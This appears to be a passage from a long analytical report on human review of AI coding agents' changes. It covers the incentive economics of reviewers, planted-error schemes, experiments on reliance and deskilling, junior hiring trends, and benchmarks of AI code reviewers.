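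### The contracting paradox

Since an employer usually can't see whether a reviewer has read a change or skimmed it, the obvious alternative to paying for time is to pay for correct results. Suppose a reviewer receives w whenever the final version of a change is correct. Checking costs her c in time and effort, the AI makes an error in a share p of changes, and she finds every error if she checks. She earns w − c if she checks and (1 − p)w on average if she approves everything unread. She therefore checks only if

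w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, which means w ≥ c/p.

Three minutes of checking costs a reviewer $5 if her time is worth $100 an hour. To make checking worthwhile, the payment for a correct verdict must then be at least $50 a change when the AI errs 10% of the time, and at least $500 when it errs 1% of the time. The check takes just as long in both cases, but at the 1% error rate a reviewer who skips it is right 99 times out of 100, so she gets paid almost as often as one who checks.

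If checking finds only half of the errors, the payment has to double to $1,000. It also depends on the error rate the reviewer expects. A reviewer whose checks catch every error, but who thinks that a 1% error rate is 0.2%, would need $2,500. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational company might respond, even if people and AI working together would perform best. The company might limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

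*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses a theoretical model to show that an employer who wants people to make an effort may invest less in an AI's reliability. For safety, the added human effort usually doesn't make up for the lower reliability. If an agent errs in 10% of changes and an engaged reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of changes still go out with an error. With an agent that errs in 1% of changes, only 1% do, even without review.

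The Wharton summary also recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, which makes more sense. Suppose 1,000 changes contain ten errors, and nine of them are in a recognisable group of 100. The error rate in that group is 9%, so the necessary payment falls from $500 to $56, and the company can limit it to those 100 changes.

### Cheaper ways to pay

The employer wastes most of the $500 because it pays for every correct change, although the payment can affect the outcome of only one in a hundred. It could instead pay a $500 bounty only when a reviewer finds a real error. At a 1% chance per change, the bounty would average $5 per change, which just covers the reviewer's effort. Companies already pay outsiders bounties for finding security flaws. But a reviewer who checks ten changes a day would typically wait two weeks between payments, and she would have a reason to exaggerate small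 faults.

The employer could also pay by the batch, for example $789 if all 100 changes turn out to be correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a 37% chance of being paid, for an expected $289. One who checks everything collects $789 and puts in $500 worth of effort, which also leaves $289. This costs the employer about $8 per change, but few reviewers would want to risk a whole batch's pay on one missed error.

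*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) seems at first to rule out such solutions. In its model, reviewers choose how much effort to make, and more effort catches more errors but with diminishing returns. The paper treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a theorem about linear payments, such as a fixed sum per correct result. Under these payments, average pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/p as the error rate, p, falls. The paper also proves that if reviewers care only about average earnings, pay must rise at least in proportion to log(1/p) under any rule based only on whether final results are correct. This second minimum rises much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, 1/p rises tenfold but log(1/p) only doubles.

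Neither theorem applies to the bounty, because it depends on whether the AI's draft was wrong, not just on whether the final result is right. The second theorem doesn't apply to the batch payment either, because its proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, whereas an employer who knows the current error rate can choose the batch size to suit it. The paradox is therefore a strong objection to paying a fixed sum per correct result, but it doesn't prove that careful review must become unaffordable.

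Batch payments are harder to put into practice because the employer has to know about the errors reviewers missed, whereas a bounty only requires it to judge the errors they report. In the billing example, finding out about missed errors could take weeks.

### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors so that it knows some of the answers in advance. If 5 changes in every 100 contain a planted error and one more contains a natural error, the reviewer faces six errors instead of one, and the payment per correct result falls from $500 to $5/0.06, or about $83.

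Their own scheme is cheaper because it pays a bonus only for catching a planted error. A $100 bonus available on 5% of changes is worth $5 per change to the reviewer and costs the employer the same. The table compares the average payment per change under each scheme when checking a change costs $5 and finds every error.

| Payment scheme | AI errs 10% of the time | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per correct result | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
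| The same, with 5% planted errors | $33 | $83 | $98 |
| All-or-nothing payment for 100 changes | $5 | $8 | $53 |
| Bounty for each natural error found | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Bonus for planted errors only | $5 | $5 | $5 |

In the general version, a reviewer who cares only about average earnings increases her effort e until ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e). Here ρ is the planting rate, b is the bonus, q(e) is the chance of catching an error and c(e) is the cost of the effort. The left side is the extra bonus she can expect from a little more effort, and the right side is the added cost of that effort. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the equation, so her incentive stays the same as the AI improves.

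The scheme depends on reviewers not recognising the planted errors. If the errors are too easy to spot, a reviewer might see only a 1% chance that an ordinary-looking change contains one. Checking that change for a $100 bonus is then worth an average of $1 to her, so she skips it. Yin and colleagues suggest planting either altered AI output or real AI mistakes that people caught in the past. The real mistakes are harder to recognise as planted, but an employer may not have many.

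They calculated the annotators' effort from a formula instead of observing anyone, so their experiments don't test whether people respond this way. Combined with a method for choosing which items people should label, the scheme gave equally precise estimates for about 80% less money on an opinion survey and 70% less on a set of protein data. These savings apply to estimating an average from many labels, which is a different problem from stopping one dangerous change.

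Planted errors would also reduce the number of real changes a code review team can check. A team that can check 60 changes a day would use three of those reviews on planted errors. Someone who knows the system would have to design convincing errors and make sure none reached users. At the company with two qualified payments reviewers, that person would probably be one of the two. In return, the company would learn what share of planted errors its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from its ordinary records. Errors would also be more common, which helps people notice them.

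### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when their AI is more reliable. Each recruiter read 44 CVs and judged which candidates had the mathematical ability for a software job. The first 12 were for practice, and Dell'Acqua scored the recruiters' judgments on the other 32 against the candidates' results in an international skills test. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was, and everyone could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

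Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each CV. Those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer, which cost about 11 cents per CV at the average wage. Those with the 85% AI spent slightly less time than recruiters without AI, and they followed the AI's recommendations 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those with the 75% AI.

The payment formula roughly predicts this. If the bonus rose evenly over the 32 scored CVs, each correct decision was worth up to 63 cents. Checking a CV would gain a recruiter about 16 cents if the AI errs 25% of the time and 9 cents if it errs 15% of the time, so checking is worth 11 cents of effort only with the less accurate AI. The close fit is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that ten more seconds would catch every error, and the extra time clearly did not.

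There is much less evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions. Recruiters were right about 74% of the time with the better AI and 75% with the worse one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point measure that also took their confidence into account, recruiters with the worse AI scored higher, but the result was borderline.

The larger problem is that recruiters would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI, which was right 85% of the time. The published averages imply that, for every 100 CVs, they overruled about 18 correct recommendations and corrected only about 8 wrong ones. More attention might not have helped, because they often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong. This may be less of a problem in code review, where a software engineer can run the code to check it. The experiment also provides little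 evidence about agents that err 1% of the time, since both imperfect AIs were wrong much more often.

### What accuracy bonuses change

All of Dell'Acqua's recruiters had the same bonus, so his experiment can't show whether bonuses help. Jain and colleagues compared raters who could earn a bonus with raters who couldn't. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and the comparison covers 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Raters in the bonus group could earn an extra amount equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right.

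Raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, not a significant difference. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. Human review matters most in these cases, so the gain would be valuable if real. But it was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers made several such comparisons.

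The 80% target may have been too hard to motivate many raters. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about an 11% chance of reaching it over 36 ratings. Raters may also have been trying hard already, in which case improving their skills would have helped more than offering a bonus. Between the first and last rounds of the study, the accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, nearly five times the gain that came with the bonus. Practice probably explains much of this rise, although the better raters may have been more likely to return.

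Paying people to think for themselves can make them rely less on AI without making them more accurate. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures with advice from an AI. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the picture themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. The second group accepted 13.0% of its answers directly from the AI, compared with 50.5% for the first, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 63.2% compared with 64.3%.

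Some participants said they chose to "solve" a picture on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. The estimated rate of this behaviour was 45%, compared with 17% in the group without the bonus, though some of these people may have worked out the answer themselves. Reviewers who earned a bonus for each comment could similarly collect it by commenting on variable names.

A third group could earn 6 pence extra, but only on pictures where the AI was unsure. They accepted the AI's answer 19.9% of the time and were right 65.3% of the time. On pictures that people usually identify better than the AI, their accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% without a bonus. This suggests employers should reward effort where the AI is weak, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports even the one-point changes in overall accuracy as statistically significant, though they are only about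 a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment had 60 people per group, and it would normally take around 2,000 per group to detect an effect that small.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They got through 23.6 pictures on average, compared with 25.4 for the group without a bonus. That works out to about 15.4 correct answers per person with the bonus and 16.3 without it. Bonuses that make reviewers more careful can therefore reduce review capacity.

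### Duty, reputation and liability

Few engineers earn a bonus for each correct review. Most have a salary, and the w in the formula stands for anything else they might gain or lose from the outcome, such as a promotion or their colleagues' respect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker's incentive to check as the sum of her reward for success and her loss from failure, multiplied by the AI's error rate. Fear of blame, like a bonus, therefore gives her less reason to check as agents improve. If a failure would cost a reviewer $450, a $50 reward gives her as much reason to check as a $500 reward would alone. If the error rate then falls from 1% to 0.1%, the reward and loss together have to reach $5,000 to give her the same reason to check.

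Finding an error can also create work. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who finds one has to redo the task. If redoing it costs a reviewer $40 in effort, the necessary total at a 1% error rate rises from $500 to $540. In their model, workers who are poor at checking may rationally stop, while better ones continue.

Companies or courts could make the penalty for missing an error very large, but it matters only if somebody traces the error to the reviewer. Suppose a traced error would cost her $20,000, and her employer traces one in ten of the errors she misses. At a 1% error rate, skipping a check costs her $20 on average, well above the $5 that checking costs. At a 0.1% error rate, skipping costs her only $2 on average, so she no longer has enough reason to check.

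Liability also makes the job less attractive. At the 1% error rate, a careful reviewer who misses a fifth of the errors faces an average loss of $4 per change, almost as much as the effort of checking. Her employer would have to pay her for that risk, or she might refuse to review. Liability could therefore make each review more careful but leave fewer people willing to do it. Oytana and Obidzinski (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how the law should divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and its user. Moving liability to the manufacturer would protect reviewers and encourage more reliable AI, but it would give users less reason to check.

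Professional duty, by contrast, gives a reviewer a reason to check that doesn't shrink as errors become rare. If she would feel dishonest approving a change she hasn't read, she feels that way whether or not the change is faulty. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes from theory, and none of these studies measured it.

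The evidence from workplaces is mixed. At the company that doubled its output, people commented on more pull requests than before, even though reviewing didn't count toward the company's target. Self-interest alone would not explain this, but most of the additional pull requests still received no comment. The raters in the DeepMind study had all read an explanation of why fact-checking AI matters, which the researchers hoped would motivate them. Any sense of duty this created was present with and without the bonus, which may be another reason the bonus made so little difference.

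Even a conscientious reviewer who has more changes than time to review them carefully has to let the queue grow or start skimming.

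## Whether reviewing skill is being lost and new reviewers trained

The fourth premise of the six-step argument is that the number of competent reviewers will not grow fast enough to keep up with agents. It could even shrink. Experts who stop practising may get worse, which researchers call deskilling. Novices who hand their work to an AI from the start may never get good, the problem The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named for. Companies may also stop hiring novices.

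The loss of reviewing skill and the training of new reviewers need separate evidence. An experiment on learners doesn't show whether someone with twenty years' experience is losing skill, and payroll records don't show how well anyone finds bugs.

The Next Web also describes "mis-skilling", in which a trainee accepts an AI's mistake and remembers it as a fact. For example, someone who learned the billing system from an agent's explanations might be sure, wrongly, that nothing resends a "failed" charge.

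### Whether reviewers have to keep writing code

People who worry about lost skill usually assume that programmers learn to judge code by writing it, and that they have to keep writing it to stay good at judging it. This is plausible, because programmers who write code make mistakes, see what happens when the program runs, and work back to the cause. The billing expert knew that resending a charge could bill a customer twice, and people often learn such things by causing the problem once.

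But much of what a reviewer needs to know is not about code. Anthropic found that in coding sessions with Claude, people in every major occupation achieved their goals nearly as often as software engineers. Sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about the subject, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. This fits the suggestion that an accountant might be a good reviewer for a payments system. However, Anthropic counted passing tests or committed work as evidence of success, and faulty code can pass its tests, as the billing change did.

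People may also get better at judging just by practising it. The raters in the Google DeepMind study became more accurate over several rounds of checking facts, without writing anything themselves. Agents give programmers plenty of practice at checking. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The engineers' work had shifted from creating code towards verifying it, and 82% said they spent less time writing code.

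Reviewers learn much less from checking work if they never find out what they missed. A programmer whose code crashes learns about the mistake within seconds, but a reviewer who approves a faulty change may hear about it weeks later or not at all. A reviewer could therefore repeat the same oversight in thousands of reviews.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that kept printing while other parts of the program ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a full solution if asked. Everyone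 could search the web.

They then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which Shen and Tamkin chose because people need these skills to check an AI's work. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be due to chance.

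The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the typical participant without AI running into three errors and having to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. This suggests that both sides of the argument about writing code may be partly right. People can learn to read code by reading it, but they may need to get stuck sometimes to learn how to diagnose a fault. But the evidence is weak, because the comparison by question type was exploratory and each type had only a few questions.

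Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
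| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. If so, the fair comparison is with the stronger half of the group without AI, who presumably scored well above 67%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so any benefit of writing code probably comes from the thinking involved.

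Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio, and the AI users scored lower at every level of experience. Even an experienced programmer can apparently finish a task with AI and learn little from it. This is a problem for the small pools of reviewers described earlier, because a new member of the payments team also has to learn unfamiliar code. She could complete tasks with AI for months and still not know the code well enough to review it.

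The experiment cannot show that experts lose skills, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand and each took the quiz only once, minutes after the tasks. It also cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up after a few weeks. The participants had less reason to learn than an employee would, since they received a flat fee, were told to work fast, and might never use Trio again. The AI users had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, not an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning because they require even less of the user.

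### Whether experts get worse

The most striking evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

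Critics pointed out that the researchers had not randomly assigned doctors to use the AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. With the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. One would expect the AI to raise that share, so the second group of patients may have had fewer growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they had got used to the AI's help, and that would be easier to reverse.

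Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The paper suggests that pilots may keep these mental skills if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation.

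For a programmer, the equivalent of handling the controls is probably remembering how to write a loop, which hardly matters for review. Following what a program does and noticing when something is wrong are closer to what the pilots found hard. Reviewers might therefore keep that skill if they read agents' changes carefully, but not if they skim them. However, the study was small and did not measure how well the same pilots flew before they came to rely on automation.

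There is less evidence about experienced programmers. Vella and Blincoe followed the same people for six months, but they asked about perceptions and did not test skill. Between June and September 2026, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 programmers to rate 26 statements about their work with and without AI. The programmers reported doing less of four things when working with AI: breaking problems into parts, searching documentation, using a debugger (a tool for stepping through a program as it runs) and talking with colleagues about technical problems. The differences were larger for people with at least five years' experience.

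Programmers usually practise diagnosing faults through these activities, so doing them less often is a plausible early sign of deskilling, though it doesn't show that their skills have declined. The larger change among experienced respondents may also mean little, because 12 of the 14 less experienced respondents had programmed without AI for two years or less and so had less to compare with.

Better studies will be hard to run. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in February that many more developers were declining to join its trial of AI's effect on productivity because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Developers who won't work without AI would probably decline a test of unaided skill too, and they may be the ones whose skills have faded most. In Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs,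 25 to 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review that cites 123 sources, found that researchers have rarely followed up on claims about AI-assisted programming over a long enough period. The evidence so far does not show that experienced programmers are getting worse at judging code, but with so little follow-up, it probably would not reveal a decline if there were one.

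### Fewer jobs for beginners

The evidence on hiring is stronger. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It compares young workers in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can do, with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. The more exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

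The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and their rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations.

These figures cover jobs from software to customer service. For software developers alone, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Michels and colleagues put the youngest group's decline at about 20% between its late-2022 peak and September 2025. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar 20% fall alongside a 15% rise in US software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. Companies evidently still want experienced engineers but are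 training fewer new ones.

The shift seems to have gone further at Anthropic. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, a blog post on how to hire junior engineers, cites the company's figure that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its engineering hires after the start of 2025. Anthropic could still have hired as many juniors as before if it had tripled its total hiring, but the change appears to be deliberate. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder, who said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

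The decline may have causes other than AI. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, report unemployment of about 7.1% among recent computing graduates and attribute it partly to high enrollment during the coding boom. A surplus of graduates could explain why more of them are unemployed, but not why fewer young developers have jobs. The end of the pandemic hiring surge is a better explanation, because software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022 and some decline was likely even without AI.

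Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since they make it more expensive for companies to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's exposure to interest rates left the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI at about 18 percentage points. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrank the 18-point gap to 9 points and made it only borderline significant. Payroll data alone cannot show why. Graduates may have had a few bad years in the job market for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

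The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, and the more and less exposed occupations had already followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a post that accompanied the paper, that the disagreement with the surveys is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. This disagreement may therefore matter less for software. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

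Graduates who can't get jobs don't learn to review code at work, whatever caused the drop in junior hiring. The cause matters to the supply of reviewers mainly because it affects whether hiring will recover. If the cause is high interest rates or the aftereffects of the pandemic, companies will probably hire juniors again at some point. They have less reason to if agents now do the work that used to justify a junior's salary.

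### The Missing Junior Loop

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) theorizes that people build expertise by doing routine work. A company used to pay a junior engineer to fix export buttons, and after some years, without either of them planning it, the company had a senior engineer who could tell when a fix was dangerous. Once an agent can fix the buttons for a few dollars, the company has no immediate reason to hire the junior. Some years later, the theory predicts, the company has fewer people who can check agents, just when agents are doing more of the work. The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop.

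A company might foresee this and still not hire juniors. Suppose a junior costs $60,000 a year more than having agents do the same routine work, and needs five years to become a qualified reviewer. If she then saves the company $100,000 a year compared with hiring an outsider and teaching them the system, she has to stay another three years for it to recover the extra $300,000 it spent. If she leaves earlier, another employer gets the benefit. Each company would therefore prefer to let others do the training.

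This incentive is strongest for general programming skill, which an engineer can take to other employers. Knowledge of one company's payments code is worth little elsewhere, and the company can rarely hire someone who already has it, so the company has a good reason to keep teaching it. The theory may therefore be better at predicting a shortage of experienced programmers than a shortage of people who know a particular system.

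The other uncertainty is whether people need routine work to become experts. Shen and Tamkin's results give some support to the idea that they do, since participants who struggled through errors learned more than those who didn't. But half of the AI users did about as well as the group without AI, so using AI does not always prevent learning. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-generated practice to help people master skills faster. If it does, a junior might need two years instead of five, and the $300,000 in the example would fall to $120,000.

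### How fast the number of reviewers could fall

A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified reviewers, 5% of them leave each year through retirement or a change of job, and n new ones qualify. The number next year is

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.95Sₜ + n.

If 50 people qualify each year, they replace the 50 who leave, and the number of reviewers stays the same. If n people qualify each year, the number gradually approaches n/0.05, the level at which arrivals equal departures. With 30 a year, it falls towards 600 but takes decades to get close.

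| New reviewers each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 955 | 920 | 800 |
| 30 | 910 | 839 | 600 |
| 0 | 774 | 599 | 0 |

The row for 40 is closest to the payroll evidence, which shows about a fifth fewer young developers. Almost everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 has since left that age group, so the number of developers in it now depends mostly on hiring since then. If reviewers need about five years' experience, the hiring slowdown that began in 2023 will not reduce the number who qualify until about 2028.

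The fall in hiring reduces the number of reviewers slowly compared with the growth of agent output. If output grows eightfold in five years, 1,000 reviewers would each have eight times as much to check. If their number also fell to 910, each would have 8.8 times as much. The fall in hiring would therefore make each reviewer's workload about a tenth larger, and the rest of the increase would come from the growth of agent output.

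Training more people doesn't help much over this period either. If the number who qualify doubled to 100 a year, there would be 1,226 reviewers after five years, an increase of 23%. The fourth premise of the six-step argument therefore looks sound for the next few years, even if nobody loses any skill and companies start hiring juniors again now. Programmers who switch from writing code to reviewing it could raise the number of reviewers faster, but their number is limited and most already have jobs.

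Deskilling could do more damage than a fall in hiring because it can affect all current reviewers at once. Suppose 30 people qualify each year and, besides the 5% who leave, another 3% stay in their jobs but lose too much skill to count as qualified. After five years, there are 787 qualified reviewers instead of 910. Smaller losses could matter even more if every reviewer had them. If reviewers normally catch 80% of serious errors and their detection rate fell by the same proportion as the Polish doctors' did, they would catch 63%. Missed errors would rise from 20 to 37 in every 100, with no change in headcount. There is no good evidence that this has happened to code reviewers, but a company that counts its reviewers without testing them would not detect it.

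The averages also don't show the risk to a small team. If only two people understand a company's payments code and each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them leaves within five years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the national supply of reviewers hardly changes. A third engineer who is still learning the system would make that loss less damaging, but a company that stops hiring juniors goes without one.

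### Practice without AI and tools that ask questions

The simplest remedy is to make people work without AI some of the time. The Next Web describes a proposal for medical training, published in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026, in which trainees first become competent without AI, then learn when to distrust it, and only then use it under supervision. However, according to the proposal, there is no direct evidence from medical training that AI stops trainees from learning. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists similar proposals from aviation and medicine, including simulator exercises and a minimum amount of unaided practice.

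A qualified reviewer who spends half a day a week on unaided practice gives up 10% of her working time, so she checks 90 changes instead of 100. This immediately reduces review capacity by about as much as five years of reduced hiring in the model above. If she catches 80% of errors when she practices, the practice time increases the number of errors she catches only if her detection rate would otherwise fall below 72% (0.9 × 80%). This comparison counts only the errors she catches and assumes that the ten unread changes ship anyway. If they wait in the queue instead, practice is easier to justify, though the company releases less. Doing this calculation properly requires knowing how fast reviewing skill fades.

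For learners, the practice is part of the training, and there is some evidence about how to arrange it. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper on university teaching, cites an experiment in which an AI that gave hints instead of direct answers reduced the harm to learning. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's results, people who asked questions about the AI's code scored far higher than those who just used it. They took 24 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for the people who had the AI write everything. The extra 23% is a modest amount of time to spend on understanding the code, but only two people worked this way, so the figure is barely better than anecdotal evidence.

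Some tools are designed to build the questions into ordinary work. Mehra and colleagues at Accenture built a prototype, SHIELD, that runs alongside a coding agent. The agent records what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. SHIELD keeps a list of what the developer has shown she understands and uses it to pick out ideas in the agent's record that she may not know. It then queues a question for her to answer in her own words whenever she likes. If the answer reveals a gap, she gets a short lesson and a follow-up question.

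Mehra and colleagues give a worked example close to the billing case, in which an agent changes a payment program to wait longer after each attempt to resend a failed message. SHIELD then prompts the developer to explain the main idea behind the change. Answering could teach her something useful about retries. But SHIELD bases its questions on the agent's reasoning, so it would probably not have produced one about a nightly program that was absent from that reasoning. Mehra and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with users. Developers can leave the questions in the queue indefinitely, so those with a target for merged pull requests may never answer them.

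A stricter version makes people explain a change before they can accept it. Mehra and colleagues cite several experimental tools that do something like this. A company could apply the same rule to its pull requests by requiring the engineer who ran the agent to tell the reviewer, in person, what the change does and what could go wrong. The explanation has to be given in conversation because an agent can write a convincing one. The conversation would also give the reviewer some of the reasoning that is normally lost when an agent writes the code.

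Companies could also train reviewers on the company's past mistakes. Most have years of old changes, including some that reviewers approved and engineers later had to repair. A junior reviewer could review a mixture of these and harmless changes, then learn which ones had caused problems. This would give her the feedback that ordinary review lacks, and she would learn the company's own system instead of a made-up one. Testing experienced reviewers on a new set every few months would show whether their skills were declining. The changes must be new to them, which may be difficult to arrange on a very small team.

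## What can replace human review

The fifth premise of the six-step argument is that nothing else can do the review as well as a competent person. Monperrus disputes this. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and that mandatory human review is unstable. He also argues that human review loses value as agents improve, because people catch fewer defects that the agents would have missed, while their time costs as much as before. He concludes that for most routine changes, human review already costs more than it is worth.

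The claim about instability has the best support so far. At the company that doubled its output, most of the additional pull requests got no written comments from a person. But a safeguard can decay before a better one exists, so Monperrus's conclusion also depends on what agents can do. He offers no new measurements of this, and he lists a controlled comparison of agents with human reviewers among the studies still needed.

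### How many defects AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that was later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the rest. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, listed 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones among its top five findings for each change, an average of 71.9%. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

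The AI found almost two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. But the results don't show that it beats people by 72% to 50%, because the 50% reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, and the test leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found.

The results also support Monperrus's claim that human review is losing value. Of every 100 bugs in the test, the AI missed about 28, and human reviewers had caught 10 of those. With Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, only people caught about 20, so the number halved in five months. If one change in ten contains such a bug and a human review costs $50, as in the earlier example, human review would cost $1,000 for each bug it catches, but about $5,000 for each one it catches that the AI missed. AI review would cost about $41 per bug.

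The AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on two very large private codebases than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private codebases were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference in visibility accounts for about a fifth of the performance gap, and the models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training.

Across the models, the AI reviewers opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but correctly identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. They mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps involved running code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed wrong AI comments to missing knowledge of the project, and 28% to code or documents outside the pull request. The expert who approved the billing change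 made the same kind of mistake.

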